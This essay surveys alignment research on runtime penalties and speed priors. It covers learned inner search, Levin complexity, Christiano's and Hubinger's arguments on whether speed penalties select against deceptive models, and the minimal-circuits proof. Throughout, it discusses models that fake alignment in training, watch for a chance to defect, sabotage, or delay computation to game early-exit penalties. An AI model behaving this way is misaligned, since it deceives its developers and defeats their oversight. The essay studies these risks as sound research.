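# Runtime penalties on learned search: solutions run inside the model and outputs run later

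## Learned search and penalties on computation

A runtime penalty is any feature of an AI model's training that disfavors computation by the model. Training may penalize each step, set a fixed limit on steps, or simply have a built-in bias toward fast models. AI alignment researchers, who try to get AI systems to pursue the aims their developers intend, took up the idea because such a penalty might eliminate models that only appear to share those aims. Whether it can depends largely on which computation it applies to.

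Suppose a customer asks a model for the shortest round trip for a delivery van with forty stops. The model has no stored answer, so it looks for a method. It might consider always sending the van to the nearest unvisited stop, or starting from any route and swapping pairs of stops as long as the route gets shorter. It compares these methods and picks one. It can then run the method on the forty addresses and reply with the route, or reply with a program that implements the method for the customer to run.

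If the model runs the method, the penalty covers the hunt for methods, the comparison and every step of working through the addresses. If it writes a program, the penalty covers the hunt, the comparison and the writing, and that is all. Put some invented numbers on it: 1,000 steps to find the method, 200 to write it down, 50,000 to run it. The bill for the route comes to 51,000 steps and the bill for the program to 1,200. A method ten times slower would push the first bill to 501,000 and leave the second exactly where it was. (This supposes that training does not itself run the program and charge for the time, which some kinds of training do.)

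### Search by training and search by the model

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, and training sets them. The usual method, gradient descent, works out which small change to each parameter would improve the network's score on the training task, makes all those changes at once, and repeats. This amounts to a search through the space of networks that different parameter settings would give, moving towards those with better scores.

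*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) calls the training process the base optimizer. It defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score well on an objective represented inside the system. Because the definition depends on how a system works, a bottle cap is not an optimizer. It reliably keeps water in a bottle but runs no search, though the person who designed it was an optimizer. A trained network may consist only of well-tuned heuristics, or it may have learned to predict the results of several plans and pick the best. In the second case the network is also an optimizer, and the paper coined the term "mesa-optimizer" for it, from the Greek for "below". A plainer name is "inner optimizer". Both terms refer to the network itself, not to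 a second agent inside it.

An inner optimizer's criterion can differ from the score used in training. Suppose training rewards a network for reaching doors in mazes where every door happens to be red. A network that searches for routes to doors and one that searches for routes to red things will score equally well, and their behavior will differ only if someone paints the doors blue.

Why would training produce a network that searches, when it could tune the right responses in directly? Hubinger and colleagues offer a toy model. Let P be the total selection effort that training can spend, counted in bits, where one bit is enough to halve a set of options. Let N be the number of distinct situations the network will meet, each of which needs its own policy. Training can build a network that does x bits of searching by itself in every situation, at a cost of f(x), and spread what remains of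 P over the N situations. Each situation then gets

(P − f(x)) / N + x

bits in all. Say P is 1,000 and f(x) is 10x. With five situations, a network that does no searching gets 200 bits of tuning for each, while putting the whole budget into a searcher (x = 100) yields only 100, so tuned habits win. With a hundred situations the same two choices yield 10 and 100, and the searcher wins. Hubinger and colleagues concede that the assumptions are questionable, but the direction is plausible enough. Noughts and crosses needs only a few fixed rules, whereas the best chess programs of the time all searched.

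A penalty on running time has the opposite effect. Training tunes the network's habits once, but the network repeats its x bits of search every time it runs. Hubinger and colleagues therefore hypothesise that penalising running time disfavours inner optimizers, and that penalising program length favours them, since a short search procedure can replace a long list of answers. Their hypothesis concerns whether search appears, not how a running-time penalty affects the solution that the search picks on tasks varied enough for search to appear anyway.

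In a neural network, the basic unit of running time is the forward pass, one run of the network from input to output. The input goes through a fixed series of layers, each of which does arithmetic on the results of the layer before. A language model makes one forward pass for every token, a word or piece of a word, that it writes. Gradient descent can't make a pass faster, because an ordinary network does about the same amount of arithmetic in every pass whatever its parameters are. But the fixed number of layers still puts pressure on computation, since everything the network works out for an output must fit within them, and any layers used for something else are unavailable for the task.

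Hubinger and colleagues describe this ceiling as an implicit penalty on time. They note that memory weakens the penalty, because a network that can store intermediate results can use them later. Developers can also change the ceiling. An anonymous post, *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* (2022), proposes starting with few runs of the network per action and allowing more only if the network performs badly. A chain of thought, text that a language model writes before its answer, similarly raises the ceiling, because each additional token requires another pass through the network.

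### The speed prior and Levin's Kt

This kind of pressure is most often called a "speed prior", a term from the theory of prediction. A prior is a weighting of hypotheses before any evidence arrives. In Ray Solomonoff's theory from the 1960s, the hypotheses are programs, and each program gets the weight 2^(−length), where length is measured in bits, so each extra bit halves the weight. The weight doesn't depend on running time, so a program that takes a trillion years to print its prediction has the same weight as one of the same length that finishes at once.

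Schmidhuber (2002), in *The Speed Prior*, proposed a weighting that discounts data which no program can compute quickly. It draws on a measure known as Levin complexity, or Kt. For a string of data x, consider every program p that outputs x, and take the lowest total:

Kt(x) = minimum over p of [length of p in bits + log₂(running time of p)]

Two programs that print the same string might compare like this:

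- Program A: 100 bits long, runs for 2^20 steps (about a million). Cost: 100 + 20 = 120.
- Program B: 110 bits long, runs for 2^10 steps (about a thousand). Cost: 110 + 10 = 120.

Kt penalizes slow programs only lightly because it uses the logarithm of running time. Doubling the running time raises the score by as much as one extra bit of code. In *Frontier Search*, Sun, Glasmachers and colleagues state the general rule that if two programs have equal scores and one is m bits shorter, the shorter one runs 2^m times as long.

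Schmidhuber defined the speed prior itself through a procedure that runs all programs in phases. In phase i, every program of at most i bits gets 2^(i − length) steps, so short programs get the most time. A program finishes within phase i exactly when its length plus the logarithm of its running time is no more than i, which is how Kt enters. Strings that turn up in early phases get high probability. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, showed that, up to a constant factor, this gives each program the weight

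2^(−2 × length) / running time

and they introduced a variant with the weight 2^(−length) / running time, which follows Kt directly. The difference is larger than it looks. Under the variant, programs A and B weigh the same. Under Schmidhuber's original, which in effect counts length twice, A weighs 1,024 times as much as B, although it is a thousand times slower.

According to Filan and colleagues, both of these are speed priors because they share two properties. First, the total probability of all strings that take more than t steps to compute shrinks at least as fast as 1/t, up to a constant factor. Second, if some program can produce the data at a given speed, the contribution of much slower programs approaches zero as the data grows longer. Both priors are slow to compute (the original takes exponential time and the variant doubly exponential time), so they serve as theoretical models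 of a preference for speed rather than tools a developer could use in training.

Alignment researchers use the term "speed prior" more loosely. In *Musings on the Speed Prior* (2022), Evan Hubinger, a co-author of the 2019 paper, uses it for a class of weightings that mix speed and simplicity in various proportions. A claim that "the speed prior" discourages some kind of model may therefore hold for some mixtures but not others.

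### Four measures of speed

Alignment researchers use four definitions of speed: the average number of steps a program takes over some set of inputs, the maximum number it takes on any input, the size of a circuit, and the depth of a circuit.

Average and maximum runtime can rank the same programs in opposite orders. For example, one program might take 10 steps on ninety-nine inputs and 1,000 on the hundredth, while another takes 100 steps on every input. The first program is faster on average, at 19.9 steps against 100, but has the higher maximum, at 1,000 against 100. Paul Colognese's *Deception?! I ain't got time for that!* (2022) explains how this matters for a runtime penalty. If training penalizes only the maximum, the first program could run another 990 steps on each of the ninety-nine easy inputs, for any purpose, without increasing its penalty. A penalty on the average would increase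 with each of those steps, provided that they occur on inputs that training includes.

A circuit is a network of logic gates, each of which combines a few bits into one. Its size is the number of gates. Its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from an input to the output, which determines how long the circuit takes if gates work in parallel. To check whether eight switches are all on, one can chain seven two-input gates, for a depth of seven, or arrange the same seven like a knockout tournament, for a depth of three. Every gate in a circuit operates on every input, so the average amount of computation equals the maximum. Of the four measures, circuit size and depth come closest to describing a forward pass, with depth corresponding roughly to the number of layers and size to the total arithmetic.

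The choice of measure affects which kind of model is selected. Hubinger notes that a strong enough penalty on depth or on program steps selects a lookup table, a stored list of the training questions and their answers, which is very fast but useless for any new question. A penalty on size is less likely to select a lookup table because a long list takes many gates, so it already favors simplicity. Hubinger thinks size is the most promising of the four measures for that reason, but has no firm argument that it strikes the right balance.

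Even with the measure fixed, which program is fastest depends on the machine. *Getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022*, a review of this literature, gives the textbook example of checking whether a string consists of some zeros followed by the same number of ones. For a string of length N, the best method takes time proportional to N log N on an idealised computer with a single memory tape, but time proportional to N on one with two tapes.

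### Why deception might cost computation

A deceptive model performs well in training because good performance serves some other aim, which it will pursue once training no longer constrains it. Paul Christiano gave an early version of the argument that selecting for speed works against such models in *Open question* (2018). Suppose a model predicts well only because it has reasoned that good predictors survive. Some smaller circuit could then make the same predictions by starting from the conclusion that it should predict well, so the smallest circuit should not contain the reasoning that led there. Hubinger argues that a deceptive model and an honest one both have to work out how to do the task, but the deceptive one must also work out that doing the task is in its interest. It may also need to keep checking whether training is over. If training penalizes this extra computation, and the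 honest model does the task equally well, the penalty makes training more likely to select the honest one.

Christiano offered this as an intuition, not a proof, and added that nearly all realistic training also strongly favours simplicity, which may have the opposite effect. How much computation the extra reasoning would take is uncertain. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) makes a rough estimate for a network with 1,000 layers that performs somewhat under 10,000 sequential steps per input. If the decision to play along with training takes ten of those steps, it uses around 0.1 per cent of the computation. Carlsmith guesses that this outweighs what a deceptive model would save by having a simpler goal, perhaps a millionth of the parameters, but acknowledges that both quantities may be too small to affect training. Looking out for a safe moment to defect could take considerably more computation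 than the initial decision, particularly under close monitoring, and active sabotage could take more still. A model that can store the conclusion "do well in training" would use less, because it would not need to derive it afresh each time.

The argument also assumes that the penalty covers the computation in which the deceptive reasoning happens. A model that searches for a method and then runs it is penalized for both steps, so it may incur a smaller total penalty by stopping at the first method that works than by searching for a faster one. Hubinger's *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (2019) builds a counterexample on this. A model that outputs a program, or another AI system that it has built, may incur no penalty for the computation used when that output runs. Views on runtime penalties therefore differ on whether penalizing the whole computation makes the chosen solution fast, and on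 whether any penalty can cover an output that runs later.

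## The case that solutions run inside the model inherit the penalty

A model that chooses between methods by trying them out must run the ones it rejects as well as the one it uses. Under a runtime penalty, all of those runs count toward the model's total runtime. A penalty on the model as a whole could therefore favor fast solutions even if the inner search has no criterion for speed. Alignment researchers use the term "forwarding" for this effect, in which a preference that training imposes on the model also operates in the model's own search.

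### What an inner search costs

Suppose the search considers n candidates. For each one the model spends, on average, m steps generating it, f steps running it and l steps scoring the result. It then runs the winner to produce its answer, which takes f* steps. The total running time is

r = n(m + f + l) + f*

With n = 1,000, m = 10, f = f* = 100 and l = 5, each candidate takes 115 steps. All 1,000 candidates take 115,000 steps, and the final run adds 100, for a total of 115,100.

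The final run is less than a tenth of one percent of that. If training could speed up the winner alone, from 100 steps to 50, it would save 50 steps, which hardly seems worth having. But the model can't tell which candidate will win until it has run them, so the usual way to get a faster winner is to draw from a faster pool. If every candidate takes 50 steps, the total drops to 65,050, a reduction of 43 percent. Halving the cost of generating candidates would save only 5,000 steps, and halving the cost of scoring them 2,500. So if two networks do the task equally well with searches of the same size, the penalty strongly favors the one that searches among fast candidates, and the winner comes from that pool. (A network can also save steps by searching less, which is one reason the candidate it picks may still be slow.)

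This argument depends on the f inside the brackets, so it applies only to searches that test candidates by running them, or by a simulation that takes about as many steps. Some searches can score a candidate without running it, as a programmer might reject a piece of code after reading it. With the same numbers, such a search would take 1,000 × 15 + 100 = 15,100 steps, and doubling the speed of every candidate would save only 50 steps, as before.

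### A time limit divided among candidates

Training may set a fixed limit on total steps instead of penalizing each step. If the model has T steps and must run n candidates, they can take at most T/n steps each on average. If the search gives every candidate the same allowance, none can take more than T/n. With a million steps and a thousand candidates, each candidate gets 1,000 steps, or slightly less because generating and scoring candidates also takes steps. A candidate that needs 5,000 steps can't finish, so the search can't pick it, however good its answer would have been.

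A sensible search gives more time to candidates that look more promising. Schmidhuber's *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* calls a search bias-optimal if it spends no more time on any candidate than the candidate's probability times the total search time. This probability is how promising the candidate looks before any test. If a thousand candidates are equally promising, each may use a thousandth of the total time, which is T/n as before, but a candidate with a probability of one in four may use a quarter of it.

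A method that Leonid Levin published in 1973 comes close to this standard. It works in phases, like the procedure behind Schmidhuber's speed prior. Each phase gives every program a time budget equal to the program's probability times a limit T, and tests the programs that the search can create, run and check within their budgets. T starts at one step and doubles each phase until some program solves the problem. With a thousand equally likely candidates, the search can finish testing a program that needs 115 steps in total when T reaches 131,072, the first value that allows each candidate more than 115 steps. For a program that needs 1,015 steps, T must reach 1,048,576. If both programs solve the problem, the search returns the faster one. Roughly half of the total time goes to the final value of T, so the earlier phases only about double the running time.

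A search that runs each candidate program to the end before starting the next will sooner or later get stuck, because some programs never stop and no general test can identify all of them in advance. The simplest remedy, dovetailing, is to run the candidates side by side. At each stage, the search adds the next program on its list and then runs every program added so far for one more step. Suppose programs 100 and 500 are both solutions, but program 100 needs 10,000 steps and program 500 needs only 100. Program 500 finishes around stage 600, so the search returns it long before program 100 would finish, around stage 10,100. Even training that favored only short code might therefore produce searches that favor fast solutions, because the shortest search procedures tend to work like this.

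The limit tightens quickly when a candidate is itself a search. Suppose the outer search is limited to a billion steps, and every search tests 1,000 candidates ten times each because a single trial is unreliable. Each trial can then take 100,000 steps. If one of the candidates is another search of the same size, its own candidates must finish each trial within 10 steps, which is too few to run a third level of search.

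Schmidhuber built a system on the bias-optimal rule and ran it on a personal computer. In about a third of a day, it found a program that prints any number of 1s followed by the same number of 2s, and tested it with up to thirty of each. Within a few more days, it found a program that solved the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between pegs, for up to 30 disks. The shortest solution for 30 disks takes more than a billion moves. Along the way, the system found opening code that changed the probabilities of the code to follow, which made the rest of the search a thousand times faster. The outer search had in effect found a better inner search, and the time limit applied to both. But Schmidhuber wrote that limit into the search by hand, and nobody does that for the searches that a neural network may learn.

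The cap also applies only to candidates that get a full trial. With a million steps, a search could give a thousand candidates a rough ten-step check and then run the best twenty for 49,500 steps each. Paul Christiano has suggested this kind of staged search, but adds that it probably doesn't help if confidence in a candidate grows only in proportion to the time spent checking it.

### How a weak preference for speed leads to a stronger one

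Christiano has also worked out what happens when training favors speed only slightly. Suppose training selects for a program with a property that is easy to state and quick to check, such as dividing a huge network into two parts with few links between them. Such a program may be much longer than the statement of what it has to do. The model can therefore contain the statement instead, with an instruction to search for a program that satisfies it and run the result.

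The ordinary speed prior penalizes a program by one bit for each doubling of its running time. Christiano uses a weaker penalty of half a bit per doubling, so running four times longer adds one bit. A 1,000-bit program that takes 2^2000 steps then scores 2,000 bits, 1,000 for its length and 1,000 for its running time. A search that finds and runs this program in 2^3000 steps scores only 1,500 bits, if its own code is short enough to ignore. Training favors lower scores, so it selects the search.

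The figure of 2^3000 comes from Levin's method, which gives a 1,000-bit program one part in 2^1000 of the time. In general, if a program is n bits long, the search takes at most 2^n times as long as running that program and checking its answer (Hutter, 2001, *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*). The check has to be fast because the search must apply it to every output of every program.

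Now the inner search is choosing the program, and it charges a full bit per doubling where training charged half. A second program, longer but faster, shows the effect:

| | Shorter program | Faster program |
|---|---|---|
| Length in bits | 1,000 | 1,200 |
| Running time in steps | 2^2000 | 2^1700 |
| Cost to training if the model stores it | 2,000 | 2,050 |
| Steps for the inner search to find and run it | 2^3000 | 2^2900 |
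| Cost to training if the inner search finds it | 1,500 | 1,450 |

The inner search finds the faster program first, even though training would select the shorter one if it had to store one of the two.

More generally, suppose training adds a penalty of c bits for each doubling of running time, and the program has L bits and takes 2^t steps. The penalty is L + ct bits for storing the program and c(L + t) bits for finding it by brute force, so the search saves (1 − c)L bits, or 500 in Christiano's example. Under the ordinary speed prior, c is 1 and the saving is zero, because the search needs one extra doubling of time for every bit of program the model doesn't store. Including the search's own code makes its penalty slightly larger than that of storing the program. If c is greater than 1, brute force has the larger penalty even without that code. Christiano concludes that, when the property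 is simple, the ordinary speed prior is about the weakest preference for speed that makes sense, because any weaker one only passes the decision to a search that weighs speed more heavily.

The post *exorcizing the speed prior* turns this break-even into a general argument against inner optimizers. It assumes that a search must either try everything or carry stored knowledge that adds as many bits to the program as it saves in doublings of runtime. Under the speed prior, an inner optimizer would then never be more probable than the bare solution it would have found. The post calls its own argument "very fake", and one reply gives a good reason to agree. Solving a set of linear equations with 100 unknowns, each 0 or 1, by trying every combination takes up to 2^100 trials. Gaussian elimination, which removes one unknown at a time, needs something like a million operations, a saving of about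 eighty doublings. The stored knowledge it requires is small, because the code is short and doesn't get longer as the number of unknowns grows.

Christiano's other case allows for this kind of shortcut. Suppose a local search, which starts from some program and keeps making small improvements, can find a 1,000-bit program in 2^500 steps instead of 2^1000. Leaving aside the program's own running time, the ordinary speed prior penalizes the search by 500 bits and the stored program by 1,000, so even this prior now favors an inner search. Each bit of program length adds only half a doubling to the search time, so in that search a doubling of the program's running time counts as much as two bits of its length.

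For example, one program might have 1,000 bits and take 2^20 steps (about a million), while another has 1,015 bits and takes 2^10 (about a thousand). The ordinary speed prior ranks the first higher, at 1,020 bits against 1,025. The local search would need 2^520 steps to find and run the first and 2^517.5 for the second, so it returns the second, which runs about a thousand times faster.

In general, if a search needs 2^(aL) trials to find a program of L bits, its penalty in training is c(aL + t), which is less than the L + ct for storing the program whenever ac is below 1. One doubling of runtime counts for 1/a bits of program length in the search and c bits in training, and 1/a is greater than c exactly when ac is below 1. So in this model, training favors leaving the choice of program to a search only if that search weighs speed more heavily than training does. This is why the inner search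 had the stronger preference for speed in both examples.

The result holds only if the search runs each candidate for its full time, the search's own code is negligible, and training finds the model with the lowest total penalty, which gradient descent isn't guaranteed to do. The ordinary speed prior also penalizes slowness so lightly that, even at double the rate, most choices still depend mainly on length. No one could run these searches, either. Schmidhuber remarks that constants beyond 2^500 make no sense within this universe. The examples are about how length trades off against runtime, and they show the direction of the effect but not its size in a real network.

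### Work that moves back into training

A time penalty may also remove much of the inner search. Hubinger and colleagues hypothesize that it disfavors inner optimizers because they do delegated work that training could have done itself. Under a time penalty, they expect training to do more of that work in advance and store the results in the network as heuristics.

A heuristic that rules out most candidates before their trials reduces n in the formula. Cutting the candidates from 1,000 to 50 reduces the total from 115,100 steps to 5,850. If training stores the winning method itself, only f* remains in the formula, and the total is 100 steps. The penalty then applies directly to the solution, so halving f* halves the total, whereas in the full search it saved less than one part in two thousand.

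Hubinger and colleagues conjecture that neither the smallest nor the shallowest circuit that solves a problem can be an inner optimizer, though they call this speculative. If the conjecture were right, a strong enough penalty on circuit size or depth would eliminate inner search.

*The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* argues that storing a result usually incurs a smaller penalty than working it out again, because a search that finds a fact must also consider several wrong candidates. The post admits that this is a vague intuition. Its best evidence is from chess engines, where programmers have steadily improved the heuristics that guide the search. Matching a few years of those improvements with computing power alone takes an exponential increase in power. This supports at least partial precomputation, though all of those engines still search.

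*Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search* makes a related argument for networks with a fixed amount of computation. It treats training as a choice among programs with at most 50 sequential steps, 100 million multiplications and additions per step, and 100 kilobytes of memory for intermediate results. Any search within those limits uses computation that could have run a better set of heuristics. Human programmers like search because it keeps code short, but gradient descent puts much less pressure on code length. The post makes an exception for tasks with few regularities to exploit, such as solving randomized mazes, where search may be the best a network can do.

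The alignment researcher John Wentworth replied that general-purpose heuristics exist, and that they favor search because they make it efficient on many kinds of problems. The disagreement is partly about what "search" means. In the post, a process counts as more search-like the more candidates it evaluates, while Wentworth would include any general method that takes a problem and returns a solution. This difference matters less than it seems for whether solutions inherit the penalty. A search that tries five well-chosen candidates takes 5 × 115 + 100 = 675 steps, and the winner's final run is about 15 percent of that. So even if Wentworth is right and training does select for efficient search, the winner's own speed still noticeably affects the total runtime when the search tries few candidates.

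Precomputation assumes that the same work comes up often enough for training to do it once and store the result. A model can't store the lowest point of every possible bowl-shaped function, for example, and a procedure that steps downhill is hard to beat. In chess, a network might store the results of common endgames and calculate the rare ones, so the penalty would affect some of its solutions directly and others only through a search. The argument also fits best where developers spend far more computation on training a model than on running it, which Hubinger and colleagues said in 2019 was true of many models. A model that writes a long chain of thought before each answer has much more room to search.

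### Changing the search through gradient descent

Where an inner search remains, training can still alter it. The network's parameters encode the rules by which the search generates candidates, ranks them and stops, and gradient descent adjusts those parameters. If developers add running time to the loss (the number that training is meant to reduce), every update depends partly on how the search affects running time.

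Suppose one parameter controls how strongly the search favors quick candidates, and a small increase in it cuts the runtime of both the average candidate and the winner from 100 steps to 99. The total falls from 115,100 steps to 114,099. If the penalty is 0.00001 per step, this lowers the loss by about 0.01, and gradient descent will tend to make the change unless worse answers add more than that to the loss. After many such updates, the network's search could have its own preference for speed that no one designed. This would answer the worry that the penalty can't affect the inner search because it is a separate process.

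The argument assumes that small changes bring small reductions in runtime. Hubinger and colleagues point out that local methods such as gradient descent can reach a design only if performance improves more or less steadily along some path to it. A search that favors fast candidates might be better than the present one, but if every intermediate version is worse than the present one, training may never reach it.

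The argument also assumes that running time depends on the parameters in a way that gradient descent can detect. It doesn't in an ordinary network with a fixed number of layers. *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* notes that even if developers run the network several times per answer, a standard gradient can't adjust the number of runs. The fixed number of layers still creates indirect pressure toward faster candidates, but only to the extent that using the layers they free up improves the answers. If a task doesn't need all the layers, there may be no such pressure.

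Some training designs make the loss depend on how much computation the model uses. *Deception?! I ain’t got time for that!* describes early exiting, which attaches an output to several of the network's layers and adjusts the loss to reward answers from the earlier ones. Another design lets the network run repeatedly on its own output and penalizes the average number of runs. In both designs, developers must choose the size of the penalty. If it is too small, it has little effect, and if it is too large, the model may stop before it has done the task. According to the post, a model that is already deceptive could also manipulate early exiting by delaying a key part of the task until the later layers, which would give it more time to compute.

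## The case that paying the penalty does not make the chosen solution fast

A penalty on total running time favors any change that lowers the total, which can mean a faster final solution or a slower one that takes less work to find. Hubinger uses this point in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* to answer a question Christiano asked in *Open question*, whether the smallest circuit that solves a problem could be deceptive. Christiano suspected not, since a smaller circuit could skip the deceptive reasoning. But he warned that this would be hard to prove, because a deceptive circuit might be so scrambled that no efficient procedure could extract the smaller one from it. Hubinger argues that the smallest circuit could be deceptive if it works by searching.

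### The minimal-circuits argument

Hubinger treats each task as a Markov decision process, a standard model of repeated choice. It has a set of states, the actions available in each state, the probability of starting in each state, a rule for how actions change the state, and a reward for each action. A policy is a function that gives an action for every state, and its score on a task is its expected total reward. Hubinger counts a policy as deceptive if it behaves deceptively in at least one state.

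The argument has four steps.

1. Take a varied set of tasks, such as classifying an image on the basis of some labeled examples, with different examples in each task. Assume that the smallest circuit whose average score reaches some bar B works by searching for a good policy and then running it.
2. Assume that on at least one of these tasks, the search finds a deceptive policy.
3. Join the tasks into one. The joined task starts by picking one of the old tasks at random, with equal chances. It then follows that task's rules and rewards and never crosses into another.
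4. A circuit's expected score on the joined task equals its average score on the old ones. If it scores 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 on three tasks, for example, it averages 0.8 on the set and can expect 0.8 on the joined task. The same circuits therefore reach the bar B in both cases, and the smallest of them is the same circuit. On the joined task too, it will sometimes find and run a deceptive policy.

The first two steps are assumptions, and Hubinger proves only what follows from them. The main support for the first is that people already use machine learning to solve such problems. The joined task is also not especially artificial. Hubinger cites Ortega and colleagues (2019), who argue that a model can learn to learn even when all its training data come from a single source, and that developers can't easily control what it learns to do.

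The circuit in this example searches for a policy that does the task, and on one task the easiest policy to find happens to be deceptive. The deception is therefore in the policy, not in the circuit that searches for it. Christiano later found the argument reasonably convincing, but pointed out that it leaves open the narrower question of whether selecting for small circuits can itself produce deception, or whether some other process inside the circuit is always responsible.

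One reader of the post noticed that the proof never uses the meaning of "deceptive", so every step would still work if the word were replaced with "prints the word teapot". The proof doesn't need the circuit to search, either. And since a single task is also a set of one, the implication holds in both directions. Hubinger therefore proved that two open questions are equivalent, namely whether the smallest circuit for a set of tasks can be deceptive on one of them and whether the smallest circuit for a single task can be deceptive. Hubinger agreed that the proof is more general than the post suggests, but replied that the assumptions would be much less plausible for other properties, and that the post discusses search to make them plausible for deception. That seems right to me as a defense of the post, though it means the proof contributes very little to the argument.

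The bar B is also an average, so it is easier to meet than it looks. A circuit that scores nothing on one task in a hundred still averages 0.9 if it scores 0.91 on the rest, so the deceptive policy needn't do its own task well. A separate bar for each task would prevent this, but it wouldn't exclude a deceptive policy that performs well. Hubinger adds that the example doesn't apply directly to real machine learning. Ordinary training fixes the size of the network in advance, so it never selects the smallest circuit.

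### What a faster solution costs to find

The argument therefore depends mostly on the claim that the fastest search does not return the fastest solution. Take the earlier search through 1,000 candidates, which uses 115 steps on each (10 to generate it, 100 to run it and 5 to score it) and another 100 on the final run of the winner. Halving the time of that final run saves 50 steps, but examining one more typical candidate takes 115. Even if the next candidate were certain to work just as well in half the time, examining it would take 65 steps (10 + 50 + 5) and save only 50, so the total would rise by 15.

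A faster solution would usually take much longer to find. Suppose that one candidate in 1,000 does the task, and that one in ten working candidates takes 50 steps instead of 100. A search that stops at the first working candidate examines 1,000 on average, while one that continues until it finds a fast one examines 10,000. The additional 9,000 candidates take about 1,035,000 steps and save only 50 on the final run, so a runtime penalty would favor the search that stops early.

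The penalty still affects the candidates as a group, since halving all their running times saves 50,050 steps. But examining half as many candidates saves 57,500, so a network may gain more from better guesses about where to look. The chosen solution can also be slow even when the other candidates are fast. If it takes 300 steps while the others still take 100, the total rises by only 400 steps (200 in its trial and 200 in its final run), about a third of one percent.

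In a circuit, the pressure for the winner to be fast is even weaker. A circuit can't stop early, so it needs enough gates to run every candidate up to the time limit. If the limit is 100 steps, a candidate that finishes in 50 saves no gates. Selecting for smaller circuits favors a lower limit, but it doesn't favor the faster of two candidates that both finish within the limit.

### How reuse changes the calculation

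These sums are for a winner that runs once after the search. Now suppose the model runs it 10,000 times in the same computation, perhaps because it has found a way to classify images and has 10,000 to classify. The search still takes 115,000 steps, but the final runs take a million, about 90 percent of the total. Halving the time of each final run now saves 500,000 steps, enough to try over 4,000 more candidates.

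In general, it pays to keep looking for a faster solution when

number of runs × steps saved per run > additional candidates × steps per candidate

The pressure for the chosen solution to be fast grows in proportion to how often it is reused. The number of runs needed to justify further search depends on how rare fast solutions are. If the next candidate is sure to be twice as fast, two final runs are enough to justify examining it. If finding one that fast takes another 9,000 candidates, the chosen solution must run about 20,700 times to justify the search.

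The same rule applies to deceptive reasoning. Carlsmith roughly estimated that deciding to play along with training might take ten steps out of almost 10,000. If testing each candidate takes about 10,000 steps, a policy without that reasoning would have to run about 1,000 times to save the steps spent testing even one more candidate. A policy that spent 1,000 steps per run looking for a chance to defect would be much more vulnerable to replacement, because a policy that skipped those steps would save the same amount in about ten runs.

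Reuse depends partly on memory. The policies in Hubinger's proof have none, so a circuit that searches has to repeat the search for every action. A model that can store the policy it finds needs to search only once. *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* warns that a model whose memory lasts across episodes (the units of activity scored in training) can spread its thinking over all of them, perhaps until no effective speed penalty remains. Over 10,000 episodes, the search above averages 11.5 steps per episode.

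But the chosen solution still takes 100 steps in each of those episodes, so with memory, a larger share of the penalty falls on the solution. This helps against deception only if the policy repeats its deceptive reasoning. If it works out once that it should pretend to cooperate, and stores that conclusion, it spreads the runtime of that reasoning over 10,000 episodes too.

### Why quick searches favor simple solutions

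If a search stops at the first solution that works, the result depends on the order in which it reaches solutions. In *Musings on the Speed Prior*, Hubinger argues that fast searches will favor the most "reachable" algorithms, which are likely to be simple because simple algorithms are the easiest to specify. For example, one way to sort a list is to go through it swapping neighbors that are in the wrong order, and repeat until none are left to swap. This takes only a few lines of code, but sorting 1,000 items can take about 500,000 comparisons. Merge sort, which sorts small pieces and then combines them, needs about 10,000 comparisons but somewhat more code. A search that tries short programs first will probably find the swapping method first.

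Simplicity matters here because simple policies may be more likely to be deceptive. A short program can combine a powerful general planner with a very simple goal, but developers want few of the very simple goals. A planner with almost any goal could still do well in training in order to pursue that goal afterwards. Hubinger therefore thinks the simplest program that does a sufficiently complex task is unlikely to share the developers' aims.

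That reasoning doesn't apply to every deceptive design. *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* considers a model that stores both the training goal and a hidden one, and checks whether it is still in training. Such a model is slightly longer and slower than an honest one, so preferring speed or simplicity doesn't favor it. The more worrying design stores only a simple goal and works out in every episode that it should do the task, which makes it shorter than the honest model but slower.

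Suppose the honest policy is 30 bits long and takes 100 steps, and the policy with the simple goal is 28 bits long and takes 110. (Real policies would be far longer, with a bigger gap between them.) A search that goes through programs in order of length finds the 28-bit policy first. To reach the honest one, it would have to try all 537 million 29-bit programs, which would take about 62 billion steps at 115 steps each. The honest policy saves only ten steps per run, so it would have to run more than six billion times to make up for the extra search steps.

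Searches that run their candidates side by side give some weight to speed, but not enough to help here. Such a search returns roughly the program with the lowest sum of its place on the list and its running time. It would pass over a 28-bit program that needed several billion steps, but a difference of ten steps is tiny next to the hundreds of millions of places between the two policies. A search that instead starts from one program and keeps improving it will find a nearby solution, whether or not it is short. Nobody knows whether solutions found this way are more likely to be deceptive.

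*Deception?! I ain't got time for that!* concedes that the fastest program might be deceptive if it runs a search that favors deceptive models, but considers this unlikely. Colognese hopes that a diverse enough set of programs would include an honest twin for every misbehaving one, which does the same useful work but idles instead of misbehaving. This is plausible for the model with a hidden goal and a check, because deleting both leaves an honest program that is shorter and faster. But if a model derives all its useful behavior from a simple goal, deleting the deceptive reasoning leaves a program that no longer does the task. Its honest counterpart has to store the training goal instead, so a search may take longer to find it.

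### Would a stored policy be faster than a search?

The alignment researcher Rohin Shah questioned Hubinger's first assumption, asking why training that selects the fastest way to do a task would produce a program that searches at all. People use machine learning to classify images because they can't write the classifier directly, but a program with the finished classifier built in would be faster than one that had to learn it first. The pressure that removes deceptive reasoning should also remove the search and leave only its result. If there were several tasks, the program could identify the current one and run a stored policy for it.

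At the extreme, the program could be a giant lookup table. In a game of 20 moves with no chance involved, the table needs only the 20 right moves. If a coin toss after each move changes the position, the table has to cover over a million situations. Shah accepted that a table might then be too slow, but thought a similar program built from more abstract rules could still avoid both search and deception.

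Hubinger's reply relies on measuring circuits by size. The smallest circuit for a few tasks is probably a table, but every new task adds gates to it, whereas a learning algorithm can handle new tasks without growing. If each stored policy takes 1,000 gates and a search takes ten million, the table is larger once there are more than 10,000 tasks. The reply is much weaker if the penalty counts steps. An ordinary program can find an entry in a sorted table of a billion in about 30 steps, so a huge table can still be fast. Shah agreed that no table can cover infinitely many inputs, but still expected the fastest solution to be a set of very good heuristics.

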